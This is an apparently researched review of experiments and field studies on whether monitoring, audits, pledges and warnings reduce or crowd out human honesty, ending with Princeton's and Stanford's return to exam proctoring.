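Nobody in these games could be dishonest, but Schulze and Frank (2003), in *Deterrence versus intrinsic motivation*, gave people the chance to be before two screenings at a student film club. They asked the audience to imagine that a 200-mark note belonging to the club had fallen down a drain and that the club needed a plumber to recover it. Each person chose one of ten plumbers on the club's behalf. The cheapest charged 20 marks and offered no bribe. Each successive plumber charged 20 marks more and offered a bribe 16 marks larger, so the most expensive charged the full 200 and paid the chooser 144. After the film, Schulze and Frank drew one answer sheet at random and paid the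 chooser and the club according to the choice on it. More than 90% of the first audience used a pseudonym.

The first audience ran no risk of detection. At the second screening, people read that a roll of a die would decide whether the club found out about a bribe. Taking no bribe or a bribe of 16 marks carried no risk. The chance of detection then rose in steps, from one in six for a bribe of 32 or 48 marks to two in three for the two largest bribes. If the club found out, it got the cheapest plumber and the chooser got nothing.

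The share of people who chose the honest plumber fell from 9.4% (15 of 160) without detection to 0.9% (two of 230) with it. The share who took the largest bribe also fell, from 28.8% to 12.6%, as deterrence predicts. People moved towards the middle, and the share who chose 80 or 112 marks, the two bribes that paid best after allowing for the risk, rose from 34% to 64%. The average bribe rose slightly, from 87.9 to 91.4 marks.

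Detection still left the film club better off, because a deal was undone when the bribe was detected. The first audience took an average bribe of 87.9 marks, which means they chose plumbers who charged, on average, about 110 marks more than the cheapest. With the die, the club's expected loss from any choice was at most 70 marks. The worst choice was the plumber offering a 112-mark bribe, who charged 140 marks too much and was caught half the time. Judged only by the club's losses, the monitoring was a success, even though 99% of the people choosing plumbers now took bribes.

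Schulze and Frank conclude that monitoring destroyed people's intrinsic motivation to be honest. They had expected this to happen because monitoring reveals distrust, but that explanation doesn't fit their experiment well. Nobody in the film club chose to monitor anyone, and the people at the second screening had not taken part in the first, so they had no unmonitored version to compare theirs with.

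The instructions may have changed how people thought about the choice. The second audience saw a table with the odds of detection printed beside each bribe. This looks like a betting problem, and most people solved it correctly. Detection also made bribery less harmful, because a caught bribe cost the club nothing. Someone who felt bad about cheating the club could feel less bad about a bribe that had an even chance of being reversed. Neither explanation requires people to feel distrusted, although both would count as crowding out.

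The two audiences may also have differed in honesty to begin with, because Schulze and Frank did not assign people at random. They ran one version before *The Usual Suspects* and the other before *Trainspotting*. The audiences had similar shares of economics students, and women made up 49% of the first and 43% of the second. Different tastes in film could hardly explain the whole shift towards the two best-paying bribes, but the fall in honesty is based on only 17 honest people across both screenings. Schulze and Frank also mention another bribery experiment, by Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner, in which monitoring had the expected effect.

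Economics students took larger bribes than others when there was no risk of detection, but not when there was. Schulze and Frank suggest, in what they call a cynical reading, that the economists had less honesty for monitoring to undermine. Similarly, in Jena and Trento, the minimum did the least harm among the least generous students. If this reading is right, monitoring is most likely to backfire on people who were behaving well without it. Women and men took similar bribes when they could not be caught, but women took smaller ones when they could, probably because they were more cautious about risk.

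Half of each audience also read that they would receive an extra 40 marks if the experimenters drew their sheet. Without detection, the extra money made no difference to the bribes people took, so there was no sign that better pay made people more loyal. When detection put the 40 marks at risk, people offered the extra money took somewhat smaller bribes, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level.

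### What the games leave out

Laboratory games can show that a reaction exists and help identify its cause. Falk and Kosfeld could impose the same minimum with and without a person choosing it, which an employer can't easily do. But the players in these games have little relationship with each other. Ploner and colleagues cite research suggesting that people mind control less from a distant authority than from someone close to them. They therefore expected little crowding out in an anonymous game that people play once, and found the size of the Zurich result surprising. By the same argument, an experiment in which players chat for five minutes about siblings and holidays probably understates the reaction to control among people who have worked together for years. Real employees can also complain or resign, while the players could only give less.

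The stakes are small too. Students in Zurich earned about $19 for 40 minutes. The largest bribe at the film club was worth about €73, but only one sheet was drawn from each audience, so a participant's expected gain was less than one mark. People may be more willing to protest distrust, or to be honest, when it costs them so little. The experiments may also understate how well monitoring deters dishonesty, because nobody risked a job or a reputation. Schulze and Frank acknowledge that fear of public shame would make detection a stronger deterrent.

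The Lyon experiment was the only one of these to monitor the same people repeatedly, over 20 one-minute rounds. Output drifted down slightly over the session when bosses profited from it, but not when they were paid a fixed fee. The session was too short to tell whether people get used to audits or grow more resentful of them.

None of these experimenters later gave the people they had monitored a chance to cheat in private, for example by rolling a die and reporting the result. The film club comes closest to showing that monitoring makes people less honest, but its second audience made their only choice knowing the odds of detection.

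## What happens when employers, hospitals and inspectors watch, and when they stop?

People usually follow a rule more closely when employers, hospitals or inspectors monitor them. Researchers have more trouble finding out what the same people do where nobody is checking, or after the checks end, because outside the laboratory they can rarely choose whom to monitor.

### False claims at a call centre

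Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, worked with a company whose employees phoned people to ask for donations. Employees earned more for each pledge, so they could raise their pay by reporting pledges that nobody had made. The company audited these claims by calling back some of the supposed donors, and the researchers varied how much auditing employees faced.

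One study examined how many employees were "rational cheaters", who respond only to gains and penalties. A significant fraction were, and they made more false claims when audits became rarer. A substantial proportion did not respond to the change. The employees who took advantage of the rarer audits tended to be those who thought the company treated them badly.

The audits had evidently been holding some people back from cheating. The experiment also gives little sign of crowding out. If the audits had annoyed many employees into cheating, some of them should have cheated less when the company eased off, but cheating clearly rose. The experiment could have missed some crowding out, though, because employees who didn't know that managers had chosen to relax the audits couldn't see the change as a sign of trust, and any resentment from earlier audits may fade slowly.

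The link between employees' honesty and how they felt about the company is weaker evidence, because nobody assigned them to good or bad treatment. Considerate managers may make their staff more honest, but an employee who invents pledges may also complain about the company to justify his dishonesty to himself.

Boly (2010), in *On the incentive effects of monitoring*, objects that most experiments in this field use dull numerical tasks, for which people have little motivation of their own to lose. He chose a task people were more likely to care about and ran the experiment both in a Montreal laboratory and in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, where participants did not know they were in an experiment. In both places, two different monitoring regimes raised effort by similar amounts. Higher pay made no difference.

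The close match between the two cities is reassuring for laboratory research. The result for pay is also informative, because people who work badly when distrusted might be expected to work harder when treated generously, and these participants didn't. But Boly measured effort only on the monitored task, so he would have missed any harm elsewhere.

### Coins, mistakes and lateness

Belot and Schröder looked for that harm in a coin experiment. Each of their 91 students took home 780 coins, worth €114.70, and earned €20 for recording the value and country of each one. A third of the students faced no checks. For the others, the researchers checked one box in four. Some of these students would lose €1 if that box contained more than ten mistakes, and the rest would lose €15 if it contained more than two.

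The lenient regime gave students almost no reason to make fewer mistakes, because an unmonitored student made about ten across all four boxes and so would rarely make more than ten in one. Students under this regime made as many mistakes as unmonitored students. Those who stood to lose €15 made about seven on average.

Belot and Schröder conclude that monitoring improves quality only when the penalty is harsh, but the evidence for the improvement is weak. Students varied so much in how careful they were that chance could easily produce a gap of three mistakes between two groups of about 30. The gap was statistically significant because they used an uncorrected Poisson regression, which assumes that people differ much less than these students did. The share of students who made ten or more mistakes fell from 23% to 16%, a difference of two people.

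The increase in lateness is more convincing, although the average delay was under five minutes in the lenient group and under ten in the strict one. Students in these groups did not report spending significantly longer on the coins, so extra care doesn't explain the delay. Belot and Schröder think the students retaliated by being late because sloppy work could cost them money and theft would weigh on their consciences. Because lateness rose equally under both regimes, they infer that students resented being distrusted, not the money they might lose.

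The design can't rule out another explanation. Unmonitored students received their €20 in cash as soon as they returned the coins. Monitored students got part of it then and usually had to come back another day for the rest. This inconvenience was the same whether the penalty was weak or strong, so it would also explain why the penalty's strength made no difference.

Theft did not change with monitoring. The nine students who stole kept 12 coins and swapped two more, with a total face value of €1.53. They mostly chose coins that collectors want, such as a 50-cent piece from the Vatican that sold for €3 online. The thieves were no later than the other students and made no more mistakes. If lateness and theft both came from a weakened conscience, they should have gone together. With so few thieves, though, Belot and Schröder could have detected only a strong link between the two.

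### Electronic monitoring across many workplaces

Employers now do much of their monitoring with software that records calls, keystrokes or location. Two research teams have pooled studies of its effects. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found no gain in performance when employers monitored without an explicit purpose. Monitoring raised workers' stress whatever form it took, but their attitudes were better when it was transparent and less invasive. The analysis covers more than 23,000 people, according to *Staff monitoring*, an article in the Tanzanian newspaper Mwanaspoti.

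Siegel, König and Lazar combined 70 samples and found that electronic monitoring slightly lowered job satisfaction (a correlation of −0.10) and slightly raised stress (0.11). A correlation of 0.11 means monitoring accounts for about 1% of the differences in stress between workers. They also found essentially no effect on performance and slightly more counterproductive behaviour, which ranges from slacking to theft.

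Crowding out may explain only part of that last result, because employers with a theft problem are more likely to install cameras, so some of the misconduct may have come before the monitoring. The lack of a performance gain is consistent with the call-centre experiment, where the company audited one particular lie that cost it money. Software that records how long a mouse has been idle doesn't check any rule about honesty, and a worker can keep the mouse moving without doing more work.

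The finding on attitudes agrees with the laboratory evidence that people accept control more easily when they can see a good reason for it. The finding on stress, however, suggests that monitoring still does some harm to honest staff even when employers explain it.

### A dropped banknote in Lyon

The best field test of whether monitoring reduces intrinsic honesty took place on the buses and trams of Lyon. For *Fraud Deterrence Institutions Reduce Intrinsic Honesty* (2021), Galeotti, Maggian and Villeval sent out a research assistant and a professional actor, who boarded separately. The assistant stood beside a ticket machine and noted which of the first few passengers validated a ticket or pass, which the rules require on every vehicle. When the first of these passengers got off, the pair followed. The actor, pretending to be on the phone, bent down behind the passenger as if to pick up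 a €5 note and asked whether the passenger had dropped it.

Passengers had a chance to claim a banknote that belonged to someone else, with no inspector around and nothing to fear. On some journeys, ticket inspectors had just checked everyone. Among passengers who had validated a ticket, 32% took the note when there had been no inspection and 51% took it after one. Among fare dodgers, the share rose from 53% to 67%. After an inspection, passengers with valid tickets were about as likely to take the money as fare dodgers who hadn't been inspected.

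The passengers could not have been taking the note to get back at the transport company, because it belonged to a stranger. A wish to recover the cost of a fine doesn't explain their behavior either. Fare dodgers who had paid their fines on the spot were not significantly more likely to take the note than those who hadn't, and ticket holders had no fine to recover.

Selection is a more serious worry, because the company decided where to send its inspectors. They were more often in the city centre, on certain lines and in the early afternoon, when and where passengers may be less honest to begin with. After adjusting for place, time, line and the passengers' apparent age and wealth, Galeotti and colleagues still found an increase of 15 percentage points among ticket holders, with an uncertainty range of about 2 to 28 points. Matching inspected journeys with similar uninspected ones gave similar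 results. Both methods can correct only for recorded differences.

A subtler kind of selection could arise if habitual dodgers spotted inspectors before boarding and validated a ticket for once. The inspected ticket holders would then include more dishonest people, although nobody's honesty had changed. This probably happened occasionally, since 55% of Lyon respondents to a 2011 survey admitted sometimes travelling without a valid ticket. But to produce the whole increase, these people would have to make up about nine in ten of the inspected ticket holders, assuming they took the note as often as other dodgers. That is hard to believe because the company keeps its inspections unpredictable.

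So the inspections probably did make people less honest, at least for a few minutes. The reason is less clear. Galeotti and colleagues favour the idea that inspections make passengers think cheating is common. Their main evidence is that ticket holders were more likely to take the note after meeting six to ten inspectors than after meeting fewer, and more likely still after meeting more than ten. Those estimates are unreliable. In the version with the most adjustments, the difference between the largest and smallest teams is 109 percentage points, which is impossible and suggests that the model is too complex for a sample of 199 passengers.

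Galeotti and colleagues' own survey also counts against the idea that inspections teach people that cheating is common. Several weeks later, they asked 160 ticket holders what share of passengers travel without a valid ticket. Those who had just been inspected guessed 29% on average, and the others guessed 31%. Galeotti and colleagues suggest that people may notice what an inspection implies about others only when they have a chance to cheat themselves. This is possible, but they did not test it.

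A bad mood might also explain the result. Inspected passengers in the survey said they were a little less happy and more nervous, but only 51 of them took part and the differences could be due to chance. A bad mood would wear off by the evening, whereas a new belief about other people might last. Galeotti and colleagues measured honesty once, moments after passengers got off, and did not check whether anyone paid their next fare. Inspectors in Lyon check fewer than 2% of boardings, so if the effect fades quickly, it affects few people at any time.

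### Hand-washing after monitoring ended

Long-term evidence comes from hospitals, where caregivers wash their hands fewer than half the times they should. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2015) followed 71 units in 42 hospitals over three and a half years. A company had given more than 5,200 caregivers radio badges that recorded when they used a sanitiser dispenser. Units adopted the badges at different times, so the researchers could separate the badges' effect from general trends and public campaigns.

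When hospitals introduced monitoring badges, hand-washing rose sharply and kept improving for about 20 months. It then declined, and after three years it was back to its level in the first month with badges, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*. That was still well above the level before the badges, and at that rate of decline it would have taken ten years to lose the whole gain.

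Other hospital research suggests that people gradually stop noticing that someone is checking. Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski (2020), in *Out of sight, out of mind*, compared human auditors with electronic counts and found that the auditors' presence affected hand-washing only for a limited time. Becker's ASC's *Can electronic monitoring systems improve hand hygiene* describes a Toronto rehabilitation unit where researchers installed a monitoring system for three four-week periods, six months apart. Dispenser use rose when the system was installed, gradually fell while it stayed on, and rose again when the next period began. Hospitals might therefore get more from occasional bursts of monitoring than from leaving it on.

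The badges helped most in units where hand-washing was already better. In the bribery experiment at the film club, by contrast, detection seemed to do the most damage to people who were honest without it. Nurses who already think hand-washing matters may see the badges as a sign that the hospital agrees with them, whereas the film club's audience saw only a table of odds.

Nine units later stopped monitoring individuals but kept counting how often people used the dispensers. Staats and colleagues report that hand-washing in these units fell below its level before the badges. UCLA Anderson Review reports a fall of about a fifth, from 35 uses a day before monitoring to 28.4 after it ended. It also gives 28.4 as the average for the whole study before monitoring began, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.

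When monitoring stopped, hand-washing fell below its old level, which a simple return to old habits would not explain. In Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*, Hengchen Dai, one of the researchers, offers crowding out as the explanation. In her account, the fear of penalties had replaced the caregivers' own reasons for washing their hands, so when the fear went, they had neither. She adds that the team had no data on the underlying psychology.

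The evidence from the nine units is the weakest part of the study because hospitals chose to end the monitoring there, perhaps because managers had lost interest in hand hygiene or because money was short. Either could reduce hand-washing without changing anyone's motives. Workload alone has a large effect. In earlier research by the same team, caregivers washed their hands on 43% of occasions at the start of a 12-hour shift and 35% at the end, which is also a fall of about a fifth. The staggered introduction of the badges makes the first half of the study persuasive, but it doesn't show why some units gave them up.

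Staff may also have taken the cancellation as a sign that the hospital no longer thought hand-washing was important. The drop would then be a response to the cancellation, not lasting damage from the monitoring. A hospital group could distinguish between these explanations by ending monitoring in randomly chosen units and telling staff that the contract had expired. If hand-washing still fell below its level before monitoring, crowding out would be the most likely explanation.

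Even then, the result would be about diligence more than honesty, since a nurse who forgets to wash her hands on a busy night has not deceived anyone.

### After a tax audit

Tax audits concern honesty, and tax offices can see what people report in later years. In a 2020 study of about 7,500 self-employed Americans, Sebastian Beer and colleagues found that audits raised the next year's reported income by 64% among people found to owe more tax, but lowered it by about 15% among those who were cleared. Norman Gemmell and Marisa Ratto had reported a similar split in Britain in 2012, using randomly assigned audits.

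The second group would be evidence of crowding out if they were honest people whom the audit offended, but a clean result does not mean that someone was honest. Auditors miss things, especially cash income, and a plumber who hid some of his earnings and passed the audit has learned that the tax office can't find them. He may also believe that it won't pick him again soon. He now fears detection less, but his conscience may not have changed. Even a scrupulous taxpayer might report less after an audit if it showed her that she had been too cautious about claiming expenses.

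Random selection allows a fair comparison between audited and unaudited taxpayers, but the split between people at fault and people cleared depends on what the auditor found, and nobody knows which of the unaudited taxpayers would have passed. Chance also exaggerates the gap between the two groups, because some people who underreported in the year of the audit had an unusual lapse and would have reported more the next year anyway.

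Arun Advani, William Elming and Jonathan Shaw studied more than 53,000 random audits in Britain and found that they raised the tax people reported for at least five years. The effect shrank over time, and faster for kinds of income that vary from year to year. This fits the idea that an audit gives the tax office information about a person's affairs. Someone whose pension the auditor has seen can't easily leave it out the following year, but last year's freelance earnings are a poor guide to this year's. Much of the lasting improvement may therefore come from continued deterrence, and taxpayers may be no more honest than before about income the tax office still can't see.

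## Do honesty pledges and reminders reduce cheating?

Audits and inspections are expensive, so many schools and employers also ask people to sign or type an honesty pledge, which is a promise to follow the rules in a particular task. In most experiments, pledges have reduced cheating slightly or not at all, and in one German university's exams a pledge doubled it. Reminders of the rules and the penalties have usually worked better.

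### Two famous results that did not hold up

Much of the early enthusiasm for moral reminders came from a theory by Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely. They proposed that most people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. Someone who has just been thinking about morality should find it harder to cheat and still feel honest, and so should cheat less.

*Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) describes the original experiment, which tested whether a moral reminder reduces cheating, using 229 people. Participants had four minutes to search 20 grids for numbers that added up to exactly 10, and two people drawn at random would earn $10 for each grid they solved. Beforehand, some wrote down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember, and the rest listed ten books they had read in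 high school. Half the participants handed in their grids and solved about three on average. The other half kept their grids and only reported a score, so they could lie. In this group, people who had listed books claimed an average of 4.2 grids, and people who had listed Commandments claimed 2.8. The reminder seemed to have eliminated cheating.

Verschuere and colleagues had 25 laboratories repeat the experiment. The main analysis included the 19 laboratories that met its conditions, with 4,674 participants. People who had listed the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved an average of 0.11 more grids than people who had listed books. No laboratory found a significant reduction, and the effect did not depend on how religious the participants were.

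The original result is clearly unreliable, but the replication is weaker evidence against moral reminders in general. In the replication, people who had listed books claimed only 0.15 more grids when they could lie than when they couldn't, compared with 1.16 in the original, so there was hardly any cheating for a reminder to prevent. The clearest sign of cheating came from people who had just listed the Commandments, who claimed about a quarter of a grid more when they could lie.

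In 2012 Lisa Shu, Mazar, Francesca Gino, Ariely and Max Bazerman reported the second result, that people are more honest if they sign a statement of truthfulness at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they sign at the bottom. They had two laboratory experiments with 161 participants in total, and data on 13,488 customers of a car insurer. Customers who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 miles more than those who signed at the bottom, which seemed more honest because insurers usually charge less for low mileage.

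*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six new experiments with 5,794 participants. Signing first did not reduce dishonesty in any of them, including one that repeated the 2012 paper's first laboratory study with 1,235 people instead of 101. All five researchers who wrote the 2012 paper were on the team. The team also noticed that the insurer's two groups had differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began, and they published the insurer's data.

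Data Colada, a blog that scrutinises published research, reported what a group of anonymous researchers found after downloading the file. The distances that customers supposedly drove were spread evenly from 0 to 50,000 miles and then stopped abruptly, a pattern no real group of drivers would produce. People tend to round large numbers when they write them down, but none of the thousands of customers seemed to have rounded the new odometer readings. Half of the rows were near copies of the other half. Data Colada concluded that someone had fabricated the data, but could not tell from the file who had done so. The journal retracted the paper in September 2021, according to a note by Mazar on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers give information about their joint papers. Data Colada later challenged the first laboratory experiment too.

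Kristal and colleagues stress that they tested only the position of the signature. Even if signing at the top works no better than signing at the bottom, both could still reduce cheating compared with not signing.

### A pledge that doubled cheating

In the German exams where extra supervisors put an end to copying, Cagala and colleagues also tested a pledge. They randomly assigned 766 first-year students to lecture halls. In some halls, the exam's cover sheet included a declaration for students to sign, saying that they would not use unauthorised materials or give or accept help. It didn't mention ethics or penalties. In every hall, supervisors read out the rules and said that anyone they caught cheating would fail, so the declaration added a commitment to the rules but no new information about them.

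Supervision was normally light. Each hall had one supervisor for every 44 students, standing at the front, and reporting a cheat meant extra paperwork. The closely monitored halls had one supervisor for every eight students, spread around the room.

Cagala and colleagues measured copying by how much more neighbours' answers agreed than those of other pairs in the same row. Students sat in every second seat with an empty row in front and behind, so the easiest person to copy from was the one beside them. The extra agreement vanished in closely monitored halls, where copying was too risky, as expected if copying had caused it.

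Cagala and colleagues report in the published paper that at least 7.7% of neighbouring pairs copied in the lightly supervised halls. Signing the declaration doubled cheating compared with halls where students signed nothing. In the 2019 version of the study, students of below-average ability accounted for the increase.

Their explanation is that the declaration weakened the social norm against cheating. In an online survey after the exam, they asked students what share of their peers would cheat if there were no chance of detection. The answers suggested that students who had signed had a lower opinion of their peers' honesty than those who hadn't. A student who has never had to sign a declaration before may well conclude that the university is asking for one because many people cheat. Bénabou and Tirole predict the same reaction to sudden tough enforcement.

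The survey alone is weak evidence for this, because students who had just copied, or seen others copy, might say that everyone copies. The published paper adds experiments that also point to the norm. The 2019 version gave reactance, an urge to resist restrictions, as a second explanation.

A more serious worry is that everyone in a hall received the same cover sheet. If one hall with the declaration had an inattentive supervisor, the extra copying there would look like an effect of the pledge. The researchers' statistical tests treated rows of seats as separate units, which doesn't account for differences between halls. They used the pledge again in a second exam, which makes a chance result less likely, but a few halls are limited evidence for an effect as large as a doubling.

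The study provides stronger evidence that close monitoring deters copying than it does about whether monitoring crowds out honesty. The second exam had no closely monitored halls, so one could test for crowding out by checking whether students closely monitored in the first exam copied more in the second.

### Pledges with less at stake

The same team then tested pledges in a setting where they could see who lied. *Commitment requests do not affect truth-telling in laboratory and online experiments* (Cagala, Glogowsky and colleagues, 2024) covers almost 700 participants. A computer drew a number from one to six for each participant, who then reported a number and earned €5 for a five and nothing for any other. Some participants had first signed a statement acknowledging "the principles of ethically sound behavior". Others had signed a promise to follow the rules, with a warning that rule-breakers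 could be excluded from future experiments. A control group signed nothing.

About 32% of participants cheated, and neither statement made a noticeable difference in the laboratory or online. Participants who scored high on a questionnaire about reactance did not respond differently from the rest.

An earlier version of this experiment appeared in *Content Matters*, a 2019 working paper by Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke. The paper reported that a moral pledge increased honesty, a neutral pledge had no effect, and a neutral pledge with a threat reduced honesty, mainly among people high in reactance. Referees questioned the experiment's statistical power, and none of these differences appeared when the team redesigned it and ran it again.

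It is unclear why a pledge doubled cheating in an exam but had no effect in a laboratory. Cagala and colleagues point out that the exam students knew the exact punishment and expected a high level of honesty from one another. Laboratory participants had a vaguer idea of the punishment and probably expected less honesty. If a pledge increases cheating by revealing that others cheat, it can't have much effect on people who already assume they do. The laboratory pledge may also have been easier to forget, because participants signed it at the start of the session and then spent 15 minutes answering questions about inheritance tax.

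The laboratory participants could have guessed that the computer recorded their draws. Cagala and colleagues cite an online study by Schild and colleagues in which promising to tell the truth made no significant difference to cheating when the researchers could observe it, but reduced cheating by an estimated eight percentage points when they couldn't. This is one of the more encouraging results for pledges, because intrinsic honesty matters most where nobody can check. The reduction is modest, though, and comes from a short task.

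### Telling students that they are trusted

*Effects of Trust and Threat Messaging on Academic Cheating* (Zhao et al., 2021) tested whether a university could reduce cheating by removing exam supervisors and telling students it trusts them, as it might if monitoring makes people less honest by signalling distrust. Of the four classes in the study, with 296 students in total, one took a supervised exam and the others took one of three kinds of unsupervised exam. In one kind, the instructor told students just before the exam that they were trusted to act with integrity. Students in the unsupervised exams cheated significantly more than those in the supervised exam.

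Each condition was a whole class, so any difference between the classes could have affected the result. The comparison also can't show whether the trust message made students more honest than they would have been in an unproctored exam without it. But any such benefit was too small to make up for the missing supervisors, which matters to a university deciding whether to remove them.

Zhao and colleagues later ran two better-controlled experiments, summarised by the education research site EdCentral. They gave psychology students at a university in eastern China an unsupervised midterm quiz, and randomly handed out different versions of the booklet within the same course. They detected cheating by counting correct answers to certain target questions.

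In the first experiment, 54% of students cheated when the booklet carried no reminder. A description of the university's honesty policy, with no mention of penalties, cut this to 32%. Two real examples of what had happened to students caught cheating, including one who was denied a degree, cut it to 23%.

The second experiment tested what a reminder adds once students know the penalties, so every booklet described them. With that description alone, 27% of students cheated. When the booklet also called the quiz a "trust exam", 24% cheated, a difference well within the range of chance. Adding the policy brought the rate down to 17%, and adding the real examples brought it to 16%. With about 128 students in each group, only the drop from 27% to 16% is clearly larger than chance would produce.

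The most interesting result is that the policy reminder in the first experiment worked without a threat. It may have strengthened students' sense that cheating was wrong. It may also have just told them the rules, since some students might think it acceptable to look things up in an unsupervised quiz. Or it may have made them think the university was paying attention, in which case it worked through fear.

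### Warnings in an online exam

In *Deterring Cheating in Online Environments*, Corrigan-Gibbs, Gupta and colleagues (2015) compared a pledge with a threat. Their first experiment used the final exams of a free online algorithms course for engineering students in India, which 632 people took at home in two rounds. Before starting, a third of them typed out a promise not to visit other websites or get help from anyone. The researchers called this an honor code, but it was a one-sentence pledge without the disciplinary system that some universities build around their codes. Another third read a warning that cheats could have their exam and account cancelled and their college notified, and typed a sentence saying they understood. The rest saw neither message.

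To detect cheating, the researchers put the exam questions on a website that came up first in a Google search for their exact wording. The site had a button to show each answer, but pressing it produced a fake time-out, and the site recorded who visited. The researchers also compared the written answers with each other and with text on the web. One question about networks used the phrase "risky edges", and two students answered it by copying from the top search result for that phrase, an ornithology paper about cowbirds laying eggs in other birds' nests.

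In the second experiment, 2,378 people completed a task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform that pays people for small jobs. They earned 30 cents for guessing what a website was about from its address, plus a dollar if they got all five answers right. The instructions repeatedly told them not to visit the website, which gave away the answers. The researchers checked the website's logs to see who had visited it.

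The table shows the share of people who cheated in each group. The pledge figures in the last three rows are calculated from the paper's totals.

| Participants | No message | Pledge | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online exam, August 2014 | 34.4% | 25.5% | 15.5% |
| Online exam, February 2015 | 26.2% | 26.5% | 12.9% |
| Crowd workers in India | 41.6% | 35.8% | 18.3% |
| Crowd workers in the United States | 18.9% | 15.4% | 10.3% |

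The warning roughly halved cheating in all four groups, although the result for the February exam, which only 199 students took, was not significant at the 5% level. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues found no significant effect of the pledge in any group. But in three of the four, students given the pledge cheated less than students given no message. Pooling all four comparisons gives a fall of about four percentage points for the pledge, which is probably not due to chance, and about 12 points for the warning. A pledge of this kind may well reduce cheating slightly, but by too little to detect in an exam of a few hundred students.

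The pledge had a larger effect on whether people admitted to cheating. At the end of the task, the researchers asked workers whether they had visited the website, supposedly so that they could discard biased answers. Among Indian workers who had visited it, 38% of those who saw no message admitted it, compared with 10.5% of those who had typed the pledge. The difference among American workers was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Promising not to cheat apparently made it harder to confess. Most research on honor codes measures cheating by asking students about it, so some of the reduction in cheating it attributes to the codes may be reluctance to confess.

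Workers who saw the warning were also more likely to abandon the task: about 13.6% did, compared with 7.4% of those who saw the pledge. Some may have left because they had planned to cheat, and others because they were honest but feared a false accusation. The researchers could not tell these groups apart, but they calculated that the warning would still have reduced cheating significantly even if everyone who left had stayed and cheated at the usual rate. An earlier paper on the first exam, *Measuring and Maximizing the Effectiveness of Honor Codes in Online Courses* (Corrigan-Gibbs, Cutrell and colleagues, 2015), raised the same concern about driving away honest students and noted that people who see a warning repeatedly may stop taking it seriously.

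Students may also ignore a warning if they doubt that anyone will act on it. In *Information and Credible Sanctions in Curbing Online Cheating Among Undergraduates*, Dench and Joyce found that telling students their instructors could detect plagiarism had little effect, but telling students they had been caught and were now on a watch list cut later cheating attempts by at least 65%. The Indian exam takers may have believed their warning because it named specific consequences, or because they had not yet cheated on that platform and gotten away with it.

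### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure cheating. In *Do academic honesty statements work*, Alm, Button and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some college students an honesty statement before an exam and found no significant difference in scores. They treated a high score as a sign of possible cheating, and they acknowledge that the result could have other explanations. In the first Indian exam, students who cheated averaged 30% and honest students 40%, and none of the copied written answers was correct. A statement that stopped all the cheating in that exam might not have changed the average score.

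Ariail, Khayati and Hulsey (2025), in *The Effect of An Integrity Statement on Exam Cheating by Accounting Students*, measured suspected cheating with proctoring software that films students through their webcams and gives each exam a suspicion score based on behavior such as looking away from the screen. Over 8,465 exams, suspicion scores were lower when students first had to say they understood a statement that cheating could lead to a failed course or a suspension. But the researchers did not assign the statement at random, and their data cover four years that include part of the pandemic, when suspicion scores were higher. Suspicion scores can also change for reasons other than cheating. A noisy dog caused one high score, and students who have just read about suspension may take more care to look at the screen whether or not they are cheating.

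The wording of a pledge probably matters, but nobody has worked out which words reduce cheating. Ariail and colleagues cite a study by Zickfeld and colleagues that tested 21 oaths in an online game about tax evasion, and ten significantly reduced dishonesty. Many of the exam studies tested only one wording, so a pledge that failed might have worked if worded differently. Mentioning penalties is not enough. In a study by Wu and colleagues, also cited by Ariail and colleagues, students read a handout on the legal and professional consequences of cheating and cheated as much as before. Real examples of punished students worked better in Zhao and colleagues' quizzes, perhaps because they showed that the university does punish cheating.

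Pledges and reminders may work better when they tell people something they didn't know. Signing doesn't seem to explain the difference, because in Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues' experiments, people who saw the warning also had to type a sentence, and they cheated much less than those who typed the pledge. The Chinese booklets and the Indian warning gave people information about the rules or the consequences. The German declaration repeated rules that the supervisors had just read out, so the only new information was that the university felt it needed a signature.

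The size of the reward affects how many people cheat but may have less effect on how well a warning works. American workers reported incomes about seven times those of Indian workers, so a one-dollar bonus was far more tempting in India. Without a message, more than twice as many people cheated in India as in the United States, yet the warning cut cheating by roughly half in both countries. But exams carry much higher stakes than a dollar, and none of these experiments varied the stakes among similar people.

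The German pledge could have been the only one to backfire because those students had thought better of their peers than crowd workers do. Cagala and colleagues' results fit this explanation, but a direct test would have to change what people believe. Researchers could tell half the students the true rate of cheating before asking anyone to sign. If this explanation is right, the pledge should do that half less harm, because they would learn nothing new from it about other students.

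It is also unknown how a pledge works alongside real supervision, because the German halls had one or the other. A student who signs and then sees eight supervisors might conclude that the university doesn't believe the pledge, or might take both as proof that it cares about cheating. These experiments also mostly measured honesty in the exam or task where the message appeared. Results from a final exam can't show whether a warning that halves cheating there makes students more or less honest in their next piece of coursework.

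## Why did universities with honor codes bring back exam proctors in 2026?

Princeton and Stanford brought back exam proctors mainly because their honor codes relied on students to report one another, and students almost never did. Generative AI made the problem more urgent because it made cheating easier to do and harder for classmates to notice.

An honor code involves much more than the one-sentence pledges that experimenters have tested. *Academic integrity on college campuses* (Williams, Tanner and colleagues, 2012) lists four parts: students sign a pledge of honesty, take exams without supervision, run the hearings for anyone accused of cheating, and must help enforce the rules. Many colleges have only some of these. In his surveys, the researcher Donald McCabe counted a college as having a code if it had at least two of the parts and some elements of a third.

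Princeton adopted its honor code in 1893. *Proctoring of In-Class Examinations* (Jarrett and Gordin, 2026), a proposal by two deans to change the exam rules, describes how the code worked. On every in-class exam, students wrote and signed a pledge that they had not broken the code. They also had to report any suspected cheating to the Honor Committee, a group of students that investigates and decides cases. The faculty took the duty to report to mean that professors should not supervise exams, and banned proctors in its own rules. The rules still required a proctor when a student took an exam alone, because no classmates would be there to report cheating.

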